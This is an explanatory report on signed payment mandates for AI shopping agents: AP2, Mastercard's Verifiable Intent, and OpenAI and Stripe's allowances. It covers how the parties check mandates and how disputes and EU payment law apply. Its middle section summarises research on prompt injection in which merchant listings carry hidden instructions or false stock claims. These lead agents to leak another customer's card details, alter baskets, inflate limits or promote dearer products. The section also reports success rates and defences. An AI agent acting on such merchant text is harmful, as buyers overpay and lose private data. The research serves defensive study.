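The agent's key stops anyone else from using a stolen open mandate. An open mandate isn't yet tied to a purchase, so someone who copied it might try to buy sneakers for themselves with it. Both open mandates contain the agent's public key, and a closed mandate is valid only if the agent signed it with the matching private key. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can pair it with a more generous one. AP2 suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key, so the language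 model need not control the key directly.

### What each company compares

The credential provider makes these comparisons before it releases a token:

- The open payment mandate has a valid signature from a key the provider trusts.
- The signature on the closed payment mandate matches the agent's public key in the open one.
- The closed mandate contains the correct hash of the open mandate.
- The mandates have not expired.
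- Any value that the open mandate fixed is the same in the closed one.
- The amount, $199, lies between $0 and $200, and the currency is US dollars.
- The payee, Demo Merchant, is on the list of permitted payees.

The merchant checks the signatures, hashes, fixed values and expiry of the checkout mandates in the same way. It also hashes its own latest signed checkout and compares the result with the hash in the closed mandate to detect any later changes to the basket. Finally, it checks that it is on the list of permitted merchants and that the basket contains what the open mandate requires.

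The open payment mandate refers to a particular open checkout mandate, but in AP2's example the credential provider never receives that checkout mandate. The merchant therefore sends the open checkout mandate's hash to the payment processor, which compares it with the reference in the payment mandate and confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.

The agent can keep some of the user's limits private. If the user had accepted three shops, the mandate could hide each name behind a hash, and the agent would reveal only Demo Merchant's. The agent can't get around the limit by hiding names, because the merchant must find its own name among those revealed, so hiding a name only shortens the list of shops the agent can buy from.

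### Changing one fact at a time

The $200 ceiling appears only in the payment mandate and the description of the sneakers only in the checkout mandate, so different companies catch different mistakes. Each row below changes one fact about the purchase and leaves the signatures valid.

| Change | Credential provider | Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts | Accepts |
| The total is $201 | Refuses: amount above the ceiling | Accepts |
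| Another shop sells the same sneakers for $199 | Refuses: payee not on the list | Refuses: merchant not on the list |
| The basket also has $1 laces, for a total of $200 | Accepts | Refuses: item not on the list |
| The agent buys after 61 minutes | Refuses: mandate expired | Refuses: mandate expired |

In the $201 case, the agent might try to pass the amount check by writing $199 in the closed payment mandate. The checkout hash would still point to a basket costing $201, and the processor has to confirm that the payment matches that basket. Even if the processor missed the mismatch, the mandate would authorize only $199, so the shop would lose $2.

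A purchase from the wrong shop fails two checks, one by the shop and one by the credential provider. A dishonest shop could skip its own check, but the credential provider would still refuse to issue a token.

The credential provider would not catch the laces. It sees a $200 payment to a permitted merchant and issues a token. Only the merchant compares the items with the user's list before the sale, and the merchant earns money if the sale goes through. An honest merchant's software will refuse the order, but a dishonest merchant could add the laces anyway. The signed mandates would then be evidence against that merchant in a dispute.

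Each check also covers only a single purchase. Someone has to keep track of earlier purchases to stop the agent from using the same open mandate at two checkouts or to enforce a cumulative budget.

### Matching a basket to a list of choices

Checking the sneakers is easy because the list has one entry, which accepts only one product. It is harder when the user accepts alternatives. In another example in AP2, the user wants one pair of shoes, in either red or blue, and one pair of socks from a brand called The Best Socks. The merchant's software has to match the items in the basket one-to-one with the items the user asked for, with nothing left over in the basket or on the user's list.

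AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, which asks how much can pass through a network of links with limited capacities. The flow starts at a source and ends at a sink. The source has a link to each entry on the user's list, with a capacity equal to the quantity the user wants. Each entry has an unlimited link to every product it accepts. Each product has a link to the sink, with a capacity equal to the number of that product in the basket. For a basket of red shoes and socks, the network is:

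```
source --1--> shoe entry --no limit--> red shoes --1--> sink
source --1--> sock entry --no limit--> socks     --1--> sink
```

Let F be the largest possible flow, Q the total quantity on the user's list and N the number of items in the basket. The basket passes only if F = Q = N. If F is less than Q, something the user wanted is missing. If F is less than N, the basket contains something extra.

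| Basket | F | Q | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes and socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Red shoes only | 1 | 2 | 1 | Fails: no socks |
| Red shoes and blue shoes | 1 | 2 | 2 | Fails: no socks and an extra pair of shoes |
| Red shoes, blue shoes and socks | 2 | 2 | 3 | Fails: an extra pair of shoes |

A simpler program could go through the basket and tick off entries one by one, but it would make mistakes when entries overlap. Suppose one entry accepts white or black socks, another accepts only white, and the basket has one white pair and one black pair. The program might assign the white pair to the first entry, leaving no match for the black pair, and refuse a basket the user wanted. A maximum-flow algorithm can revise earlier assignments, and it always finds a complete match if there is one.

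The rule works well for a short, definite shopping list but poorly for the weekly groceries. It requires exact quantities, so it can't express "up to three tins of tomatoes" or "eggs if they have any". It also can't divide one list between two checkouts. The user would have to list every acceptable product with an exact quantity, or leave out the item rule and restrict only the shop and the price. In one of AP2's own scenarios, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The protocol has a rule for the price but none for "close", so the agent would have to list the acceptable seats. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet such a request may ask the user to come back and confirm.

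### Why an unknown limit must count as a failure

Version 0.2 also has no rule for the delivery address, which was one of the most useful limits on the grocery order. Companies can define new kinds of limit, however, so suppose a wallet company adds one for addresses, and the sneaker buyer signs a mandate that allows delivery only to her home. Demo Merchant's older software doesn't recognize the new limit. If the software ignored unfamiliar limits, it would accept an order to a stranger's address despite the mandate she signed.

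The same problem arises with any limit. A checker that skips a limit it cannot resolve may allow a purchase the user did not authorize, while a checker that refuses can at worst block one the user did authorize. AP2 requires the checker to refuse. The merchant can report that it could not resolve the limit, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the exact basket. This is safe but inconvenient, so a new kind of limit will save users little effort until many merchants can check it.

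### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed a similar format called Verifiable Intent. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) builds the record in three layers. Each of the first two layers specifies the key that must sign the next one.

| Layer | Signed by | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company that provides the card credential | User's identity, last four digits of the card, public key of the user's device | About a year |
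| User | The user's device | Limits on the purchase and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent | The agent | Final payment details for the card network and final basket for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

If the user is present to approve the exact purchase, the agent layer isn't needed, and the user layer lasts about 15 minutes. As in AP2, a checkout hash connects the payment to the basket.

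The issuer layer gives merchants better evidence of consent than the signature in the sneaker example. A company already familiar with the cardholder vouches for the key on the cardholder's device, so the merchant doesn't have to trust the agent's provider. AP2 supports this arrangement but does not require it.

The user layer's longer lifetime gives an agent time for slow tasks, such as watching for a price drop, which may take a month. But anyone who takes control of the agent during that month can also use the permission. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish, which was an hour in the sneaker example.

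Mastercard also distinguishes limits that software enforces, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive details such as brand, colour and size. If a shop uses one product number for every size, the sneaker buyer's signed description of "women's 9" would not by itself stop an order for size 6. In AP2's example, the product number includes the size.

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, says that AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how they represent it and verify it as evidence. The documents overlap more than his description suggests, since both define signed limits, agent keys and checkout hashes.

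### Spending allowances and proof of identity

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a simpler scheme in September 2025 as part of their Agentic Commerce Protocol. When a user confirms a purchase in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor with an allowance. The allowance covers a single payment and specifies a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The processor returns a token that works only within those limits.

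With a $200 allowance for Demo Merchant, the processor would refuse a charge of $201 or a charge from another shop. It would not refuse the $1 laces, because the allowance has no list of items. The larger difference from AP2 is that the user signs nothing. The merchant and the processor rely on OpenAI's assurance that the user agreed, so there is less independent evidence if someone later questions the purchase. In return, the scheme has fewer parts that can go wrong, because the agent needs no signing key and one company can check all the limits. The scheme best suits a purchase that the user has just confirmed, since the allowance is tied to a particular checkout session.

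Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals with identity. Online shops try to block automated visitors because many are hostile, so they need a way to recognize legitimate shopping agents. Under the protocol, the agent signs its requests to the shop's website. The signature covers the shop's web address, the page, the time and a single-use number. The shop looks up the agent's public key in a directory and checks the signature.

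A valid signature proves that a recognized agent recently sent this request to this shop, but not that the user wanted gold sneakers or set a limit of $200. An agent that has obeyed an injected instruction will still produce valid signatures. A shop could therefore use Visa's protocol to decide whether to deal with an agent, and a mandate to decide whether to accept its order.

### Deployment and standards as of late 2026

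Agents already shop for people, but signed mandates are at an earlier stage. AP2's sample agents use simulated payment providers. Google has a feature that buys things on a store's own website at the user's direction. According to the documentation, this feature is separate from AP2, which is expected to become critical "in the near future", when users delegate whole purchases to agents. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes payments without the user present as a main feature of AP2 version 0.2.

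The card networks are building products around similar ideas. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), promised in March to add Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay, the company's payment service for agents, "in the coming months". The specification was still a draft, version 0.1, in the spring. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November. These announcements reveal little about how many real purchases depend on a signed mandate.

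Merchants may have to support several of these systems. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, because different protocols handle different parts of a purchase. The companies involved seem to expect this too. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three firms were trying in September to make their protocols work together.

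Formal standardization began on April 28, 2026, when the FIDO Alliance (2026), best known for passkeys, announced two lines of work. A new group on authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is studying how users can safely delegate actions to agents. The existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. Google contributed AP2 as a starting point, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent.

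Since then, the Alliance appears to have published explanations of the work but no finished specification from either group. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups as still developing their documents. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling on the industry to establish open standards, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). McConvey (2026), in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, describes new shopping agents arriving that month while FIDO, Visa, Mastercard and the card-standards body EMVCo were still working on their frameworks.

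A company that adopts AP2 before FIDO finishes has to work from version 0.2, which still has flaws. For example, AP2 defines the limits on an amount as whole numbers of cents, but the example beside that definition sets a maximum of 100.50. If the wallet wrote the $200 sneaker ceiling as 200, meaning dollars, and the credential provider read it as cents, the provider would refuse the $199 payment. If the wallet wrote 20000, meaning cents, and the provider read it as dollars, the ceiling would become $20,000.

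## What a valid payment mandate does not prove

A mandate can have valid signatures, matching hashes and a price below the ceiling, and still lead to a purchase the user did not want. The signatures protect its text only after it is signed. By then, a language model has read the product listings, compared the offers and written the terms that the user approves, and merchants wrote much of what it read.

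AP2's designers think prompt injection cannot be prevented, so they try to limit the damage. AP2's security notes say that an injected agent may choose malicious or poor products, but that the mandate's limits keep the worst financial and logical effects "strictly bounded". How much this assures the user depends on what those limits cover.

### What the bound covers

For the gold sneakers, the most a hijacked agent and a greedy shop could do in one purchase is raise the price from $199 to the $200 ceiling.

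Other mandates protect the user much less, because the limits are optional. A user who sets a $1,000 ceiling but lists no items has authorized the agent to spend up to $1,000 on anything the shop sells.

The ceiling also applies to each purchase separately, so an agent that used the sneaker mandate twice would spend $398. AP2 forbids the model to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. It is odd to rely on the model to follow this rule, since the model may be the attacker. The payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to.

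Mandates do not limit all of the agent's actions. For example, before it has a basket, the agent can ask the user's wallet which cards are available without any mandate limiting that request.

### The agent drafts its own limits

AP2 relies on the signed mandate to stop an agent from "hallucinating" an incorrect purchase. This is partly circular, because the model whose mistakes the mandate should catch also wrote the mandate. The only independent check is the user reading the mandate on the trusted surface.

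Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrate how a merchant can exploit this:

1. A user asks for one camera for no more than $50. A second model inside the shopping agent compares the draft mandate with the request and should raise an alarm if they differ.
2. An update to the second model's instructions lets it accept differences that the circumstances seem to justify.
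3. The merchant's catalogue explains that a $50 purchase may need room for up to $80. The merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
4. The agent copies the range into the open payment mandate and leaves out the list of permitted payees. The second model accepts the merchant's explanation.
5. The trusted surface shows the $80 ceiling and the missing payee limit as room for costs at checkout. The user approves.
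6. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Every check after step 5 succeeds. The trusted surface displayed the limits accurately, and the user saw a plausible explanation and no warning. The attack needs a weakened second model and a user who asks for $50 and then accepts $80. Many people would notice the higher number, but fewer would notice that a list of payees was missing.

Aviv and colleagues recommend moving the comparison out of the model. Text from a merchant could be used to report a price but never to justify a higher maximum, and the trusted surface would refuse any maximum above the user's limit. The trusted surface would therefore have to get the $50 figure from the user, not from the agent. The user could type it there, or the software could store the original request where the agent can't edit it.

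### The first tests of AP2

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta appear to have published the first prompt-injection tests of AP2, in *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026). They built a shopping system with four agents, all running Gemini-2.5-Flash, and gave it one task, finding basketball shoes for outdoor use. They ran it ten times without an attack and ten times with each of two attacks.

In the first attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description. The merchant's product came first in all ten rankings, and in six of them it plainly contradicted the user's request. Without the attack, no irrelevant product came first. In the second attack, a malicious user tried to get the system to reveal other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten attempts.

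The samples are small, and two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues showed that the first attack changed an on-screen ranking, but not that it led to a purchase, and they tested no defence. Their tests predate version 0.2, but nothing in that version controls how a model ranks products.

### Three ways to corrupt a purchase

In September, a much larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), tested version 0.2 using Google's sample agents. In its scenarios, the user is honest and the attacker is a merchant who controls the free text in its listings but no keys, wallet or model.

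The paper uses the mandate names from AP2's first version. Its "intent mandate" is the user's signed request, and the limits in that request now go in the open mandates. Its "cart mandate" corresponds to the merchant's signed checkout and the closed checkout mandate that approves it. The payment mandate has kept its name.

Each of the three attacks corrupts a different part of the purchase:

| Attack | What the merchant's text changes | Model | Successes |
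|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Whose payment methods the agent looks up | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 90% of 50 |
| Branded Whisper | The items, prices or payee in the basket | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 56% of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | Which of the displayed products the agent prefers | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 73.3% of 90 |

In the first attack, the text contains an instruction to query the wallet for another customer's account as well as the user's. The wallet returns a label for that customer's card, such as its brand and last four digits. This gives the agent private information about the other customer, but not a card number it could charge. The wallet accepts a name from the agent without checking whose authority is behind it, and Hardy's compiler failed in much the same way.

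The second attack also uses an instruction to make the agent add an item nobody requested, change a price or send the payment to someone else. The resulting basket has valid signatures but no longer matches the listing.

The third attack uses a factual claim instead of an instruction, for example that a cheaper product has been discontinued and a more expensive one has replaced it. The agent reasons from the claim and recommends the more expensive product. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages therefore does not help much against this attack.

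The first two success rates are for the sample agents' default model, and the third is for its successor. On the older model, the third attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time. The researchers also improved the wording of their attacks over three rounds, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 90% and the second's from 14% to 56%. The final figures therefore describe a persistent attacker facing an agent with no added defence.

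Louck and colleagues also used no human subjects. They tested the sample agent in AP2's mode for purchases with the user present, which leaves the mandate's limits empty and relies on the user to inspect the exact basket. The rates therefore measure how often the agent made a corrupted request or choice, not how often a person would have paid. A careful user might spot an unrequested item but would have little chance of spotting a false claim about stock, because the basket would contain a real product at its real price.

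### Newer and larger models did not reliably resist

The third attack succeeded on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models were not safer, with Gemini 2.5 Pro following the false claim 61.9% of the time and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro following it 67.1% of the time. The researchers first recorded a rate of zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then found that a limit on output length had cut off its replies before they named a product.

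They tested two models from other companies for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the claim 41.1% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 typically asked the merchant about availability, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore learn to treat a merchant's claim as something to verify. This is little help to a shop or bank that receives a mandate, which did not choose the model and can't tell from the signature how the agent reached its decision.

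Google's consumer assistant responded differently to the same false claim depending on how it received it. When the researchers pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve. A page without the sentence never had that effect. Merchants' text normally reaches an agent through fetched pages, so the assistant was least protected on the route an attacker would be most likely to use. The groups are small, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

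### A dearer pair under the ceiling

Suppose a buyer wants running shoes from Demo Merchant and would accept either model A, which costs $120, or model B, which costs $195. She signs open mandates that list both, with a ceiling of $200, and leaves the agent to choose. Demo Merchant's page states that the maker has discontinued model A and that model B replaces it. In fact, model A is in stock. The agent believes the page and buys model B.

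The credential provider finds a permitted payee and an amount below $200. The merchant finds a permitted item in the right quantity. The hashes match because nobody altered the basket. The buyer authorized this purchase, but she paid $75 more than she needed to.

No check that only compares the signed documents could have caught this. Suppose a checker computes its answer *f*(*m*, *b*) from only the mandate *m* and the basket *b*. If model A really had sold out, the same buyer would have signed the same *m*, and the agent would have produced the same *b*. The checker must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it either lets the deception through or blocks an honest sale. To do better, it would need a fact about the stock from a source that the merchant doesn't control.

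A lower ceiling changes which error occurs:

| Ceiling | The claim is false | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | The agent buys model B, and the buyer overpays by $75 | The agent buys model B, which the buyer would accept |
| $130 | The provider refuses model B, and the agent can still buy model A | The provider refuses model B, and the buyer gets no shoes |

The $200 ceiling leaves excess authority, and the $130 ceiling causes a false refusal. The buyer can't choose well between them without knowing whether model A is in stock, which is one of the things she wanted the agent to find out.

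### What A-VIP adds

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which makes comparisons that AP2 does not. It relies mainly on ordinary code and does not assess whether a merchant's text is honest.

A-VIP counters the first attack by preventing the agent from naming an account. The agent sends only the identifier of its current session, and the wallet identifies the user from the login. The wallet then returns a token that works once, for one merchant and one basket. An attacker can still inject an instruction to request a stranger's card, but the agent has no way to make that request. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler check, in which the wallet refuses accounts that don't belong to the session, would also stop the leak. They prefer the token because a different merchant cannot reuse it.

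Against the second attack, A-VIP records what the merchant displayed. When the agent receives a listing, ordinary code saves each product's identifier, price and currency. It later accepts the signed basket only if:

- every line matches a product and price in the saved listing;
- no quantity exceeds what the user asked for;
- the currency matches, and the total equals the sum of the lines;
- the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product.

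A-VIP also rejects a mandate that is reused or lasts too long, and a second basket under the same approval. Together these checks caught all seven kinds of altered basket in the tests.

The researchers report no false positives for these comparisons, since an honest basket matches its listing by definition, however the merchant words its descriptions. Their secondary defence, a scanner that looks for suspicious wording, wrongly blocked 12% of 50 unusual but honest texts. It also missed some rewritten instructions, including 79% of those aimed at the basket. The comparisons don't depend on wording, but they do assume that prices stay the same between display and checkout. Tax and shipping can appear as separate lines, but if a shop raised a price in the meantime, the agent would presumably have to fetch the listing again.

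A-VIP cannot block the third attack in this way. The researchers ran 68 baskets from successful attacks through the comparisons, which correctly accepted all of them because each contained a displayed product at its displayed price.

For these cases, A-VIP can only alert the user to the choice. If the user set no budget, it compares the basket with the cheapest product that meets the request and asks for confirmation when the agent chose a more expensive one. This check flagged all 68 baskets, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests in which the user wanted the more expensive product and had stated no budget. It did not interrupt the eight that stated a budget, because A-VIP treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount.

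Louck and colleagues write that a stated budget removes unnecessary prompts without reducing coverage. That is hard to reconcile with the running shoes example, where the buyer set a ceiling of $200, so A-VIP would treat the $195 purchase as approved and would not prompt her. If it prompted users about every more expensive choice regardless of budget, it would catch this case, but it would also have interrupted all 24 legitimate requests. Even then, a prompt helps only if the user reads it and doesn't simply accept the agent's explanation that model A is no longer available.

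The researchers reported the wallet leak to Google's vulnerability reward programme. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the fix was waiting on another change. When the researchers wrote the paper, the usual 90-day disclosure period had ended and the leak still worked on the current sample software. They separately reported the attacks based on factual claims, which Google was still reviewing.

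### A catalogue of 48 threats

The camera case comes from a broader survey of AP2 version 0.2, in which Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol, such as a single agent on each side, a marketplace that acts for many sellers, or a set of tools that buyer and seller share. They scored each threat by averaging a standard measure of how severe a software vulnerability is with a measure of how much using agents worsens it, then reduced the result by 3% because nobody had yet seen the attacks in real use. Eight threats reached 7 out of 10, the threshold for high risk, in at least one deployment.

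Misleading material that reaches the agent before signing, the main threat in the camera case, scored 7.2. Other high-rated threats have little to do with persuading a model. In one, a wallet company serves many merchants from one database and returns a payment token to the wrong merchant. In another, a thief with a stolen card runs a shopping agent and has it report that the transaction is low-risk and that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The sample software let the agent fill in that report. The mandate's signatures can be valid in both cases.

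Aviv and colleagues built their own system to demonstrate these attacks because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. Their demonstrations cover all eight high-rated threats and show that the attacks can work on software built to the specification. They don't show how often real deployments make the same mistakes, or whether a bank's fraud checks would then stop the payment. The severity ratings seem fairly consistent, since eight outside raters placed threats in the same band as the original rater in 111 of 120 judgments. But agreement among people applying the same scoring rules is weak evidence of how likely an attack is.

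### Reused and redirected mandates

Version 0.2 did fix some earlier weaknesses. In February, before its release, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, a paper by four eBay researchers (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), described two ways to misuse a genuine mandate. In a replay, someone submits a valid mandate more than once. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent that receives no answer may try again. In a context-binding failure, someone uses a mandate for a different merchant or task than the one it was meant for.

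The proposed remedy is a gateway that every request must pass through. Each mandate contains a random number, and the gateway records that number on first use and rejects any later request that reuses it. The mandate also contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The gateway recomputes the hash from the actual request, so a change to any of these four produces a mismatch.

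In simulations, a checker that tested only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while the gateway stopped all of them and added about 3.8 milliseconds. The simpler checker had no rule against either attack, so this difference is unsurprising. The useful finding is the short delay, which held at 10,000 transactions per second.

Version 0.2 largely solves the second problem, because the checkout hash and the agent's key tie each payment to one basket at one shop.

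The first problem partly remains, because AP2 still relies on the agent not to reuse an open mandate. Aviv and colleagues kept replay on their list as a medium risk, scoring it 6.3 with one shopping agent and 6.7 with several, which could all use the same permission at once.

They also demonstrated how an attacker can bypass the new protections. The attacker answers the agent's search for a merchant with an address one character different from the correct one. If the agent's software accepts near matches, it connects to a service that supports only version 0.1, and the purchase goes ahead without the newer checks. Requiring an exact match prevents this.

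### Whether a bounded loss is enough

A defender of AP2 can reply that its designers promised only to limit the buyer's loss, not to ensure a good purchase. The buyer of the running shoes agreed to spend up to $200 and spent $195. A human assistant might also have believed the shop.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Louck and colleagues. They took corrupted purchases from tests of 27 models and applied two AP2 limits, a list of permitted payees and a ceiling on the amount:

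| Change to the purchase | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | The payee list refused all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price refused all of them |
| Extra item within the displayed total | 597 | The ceiling accepted all of them |
| Dearer product promoted | 567 | A tight ceiling refused all of them, but a generous one would not |

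Checking the limits took only two simple comparisons, and it stopped the outright thefts no matter how thoroughly the merchant had deceived the model. AP2's list of permitted items should also catch the extra items, but, as with the sneaker buyer's laces, only if the merchant is honest.

The reply works less well for the camera and wallet cases. The camera buyer wanted a $50 limit but signed an $80 one because the merchant had influenced the number. The stranger whose card details leaked had signed nothing, and a spending limit does not keep private information from leaking.

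AP2's documentation also presents the signed mandate as the answer to incorrect purchases, which is a stronger claim than that it limits the loss. A mandate rules out purchases beyond its limits, but the model still chooses what to buy within them.

A small loss for each buyer can also add up to a large gain for the seller, because one false sentence on a product page can mislead many agents. If 1,000 agents each bought model B for an extra $75, the shop would take in $75,000 more. Every purchase would stay within its buyer's ceiling, so none of the buyers would have a failed check to show their bank.

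## Mandates as evidence in disputes and under payment law

A buyer can still ask for her money back even if she has no failed check to show her bank. The mandates she signed, which let software stop an order that breaks her limits before a purchase, then help people decide who should bear the loss.

A record can fail as a check and still serve as evidence in a dispute, as with the laces that a dishonest merchant adds to the sneaker order. People who settle disputes can take weeks over a case, look at photographs of the goods and work out what a phrase like "close to the main stage" meant, while a checker has only a moment. But evidence is useless unless someone has kept it and will hand it over.

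Evidence can also count against the person who created it. AP2 describes its combined records as "non-repudiable", meaning that signers can't credibly deny what they signed. A user who approves generous limits therefore gives the merchant a good defence.

### How AP2 reconstructs a purchase

AP2's dispute procedure brings together the checkout mandate, the payment mandate and the receipt for each. The investigator then makes five checks:

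1. The checkout mandate passes the tests that the merchant should have made before the sale, including the comparison of the basket with the user's limits.
2. A fresh hash of the merchant's signed checkout matches the one in the closed checkout mandate.
3. The checkout receipt contains the hash of that closed checkout mandate.
4. The payment mandate belongs to the same checkout.
5. The payment receipt contains the hash of the closed payment mandate.

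In the diagram below, each arrow stands for a hash of the document it points to.

```
checkout receipt --> closed checkout mandate --> merchant's signed checkout
payment receipt  --> closed payment mandate  --> merchant's signed checkout
```

A merchant therefore can't substitute a different basket after a complaint without breaking one of these links. If all the checks pass, the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify who should then pay, how long anyone must keep the documents or how an investigator obtains them.

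Mandates could be difficult to obtain in a dispute. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may all have the payment mandate and its receipt, but only the agent and the merchant can supply the checkout documents. A bank that receives a complaint may therefore know the amount and the payee but not what was bought. It has to ask the merchant or the agent's provider, either of which may stand to lose from the dispute. They can't alter the documents undetected, but they may have deleted them. AP2 suggests that a later version could let investigators request the checkout mandate automatically, using the transaction identifier in the payment mandate.

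Even a complete set of mandates leaves out the user's conversation with the agent, the pages the agent read, the products it rejected and the condition of the goods. If the agent's provider signed on the user's behalf, the set also depends on the provider's word that the user agreed. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, similarly complains that being listed in a card network's register of approved agents shows a merchant that the network recognizes the agent, but is not legally recognized proof of whom the agent acts for or what that person authorized. Birch hopes that eIDAS, the EU's framework for electronic identity and signatures, can supply that proof.

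### A dispute over running shoes

Suppose a user asks her agent for "running shoes under $200". The agent drafts open mandates that allow one pair from Demo Merchant, list forty models the shop sells as running shoes and set a $200 ceiling. She approves them. The agent buys a $199 pair that the shop described accurately but that has thin soles and bad reviews. All five AP2 checks pass, but she wants her money back.

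She argues that no runner would have chosen these shoes. That may be true, but she signed a list that included them and set no standard of quality. An ordinary return is probably her best option. In the EU, buyers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, while in the United States she would depend mainly on the shop's returns policy.

The merchant can answer that it sold a permitted model at the displayed price. The user can't easily deny that a contract exists on the grounds that only software agreed to it. Most US states have adopted a model law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, who works for Worldpay, a payment processor that serves merchants, calls a dispute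 without a signed mandate a "coin flip" and adds that card issuers tend to side with the cardholder. Merchants can often win complaints that a product "isn't what I wanted", Suresh says, but they have to pay to contest each one.

The card issuer sees a $199 payment to a permitted shop. If the user reports fraud, her own mandates contradict her claim. She could ask for a chargeback, in which the issuer reverses a card payment, but the shoes arrived as described. Suresh says existing rules don't make clear how to handle a purchase in which the agent misunderstood the shopper.

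The agent's provider can point out that the agent stayed within the limits, but this defence is weaker than the merchant's because the agent also drafted those limits. The user might sue over a defective product or a broken contract, but bankers, lawyers and consumer advocates at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims. Legal fees could easily exceed $199, and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group.

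So she will probably bear the loss unless the shop takes the shoes back or another company decides to pay. Other facts could change the result. The last column below is a prediction because AP2 does not assign liability.

| What happened | What the AP2 records show | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charged $215 | A payment above the ceiling, or one that doesn't match the basket | The company that skipped the check |
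| The shop sent a different model | The correct model in the signed checkout | The merchant, once she proves what arrived |
| The shop's page falsely said that a better pair was unavailable | A valid purchase | The user, unless someone saved the page |
| The agent listed walking shoes by mistake | A valid purchase from a list she approved | The user, unless the provider accepts responsibility |

### Europe's rule of one amount and one payee

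European law already uses a narrow kind of intent record for payments. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), banks must normally apply strong customer authentication to online payments. This requires two independent kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, PSD2 adds dynamic linking, which makes each authentication valid for only one amount and one payee. For example, a customer's banking app shows a payment of €199 to Demo Merchant. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the app produces a code for that payment. If someone changes the amount to €205 or redirects the money, the code no longer works.

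AP2's purchases with the user present fit this rule well because she approves an exact basket and payment, but purchases made in her absence fit it badly. In the evening she might use her fingerprint to authorize up to €200 at any of three shops, and at 3 a.m. the agent might find a pair of shoes for €187 at one of them. Nobody knew the final amount or payee when she gave her authorization. The bank could ask her to authenticate again, but that defeats the purpose of delegating the purchase. Suresh writes that PSD2's rules, as written, can prevent an agent's transaction from completing. A second authentication would protect her from an overcharge or a redirected payment, but it would not help her judge the quality of the shoes.

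Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that most agent purchases won't get around this problem by qualifying as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. In an MIT, such as a gym's monthly fee, the customer authenticates once at the start and the merchant makes the later charges without her. A customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment herself. The regulation also requires her to give permission for an MIT to the payee, whereas she normally gives an agent's mandate to the agent, and it waives authentication only for payments that happen without her involvement.

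Berryman thinks a customer could still give a standing mandate to the shop itself. She would authenticate once if she set it up remotely and her payment provider was involved. This could work for weekly groceries from one supermarket but not for an agent that compares shops. Marking an agent's purchase with the code for "other payment" in the card industry's authentication messages wouldn't help, because the code only records how the sender classifies the purchase. Berryman writes from experience in payment authentication, but a court or regulator could interpret the legal text differently.

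### The Payment Services Regulation

The new regulation is not yet law. The Council of the EU adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026. Parliament's second reading was still to come in early November, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the rules will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, so they can't take effect before mid-2028.

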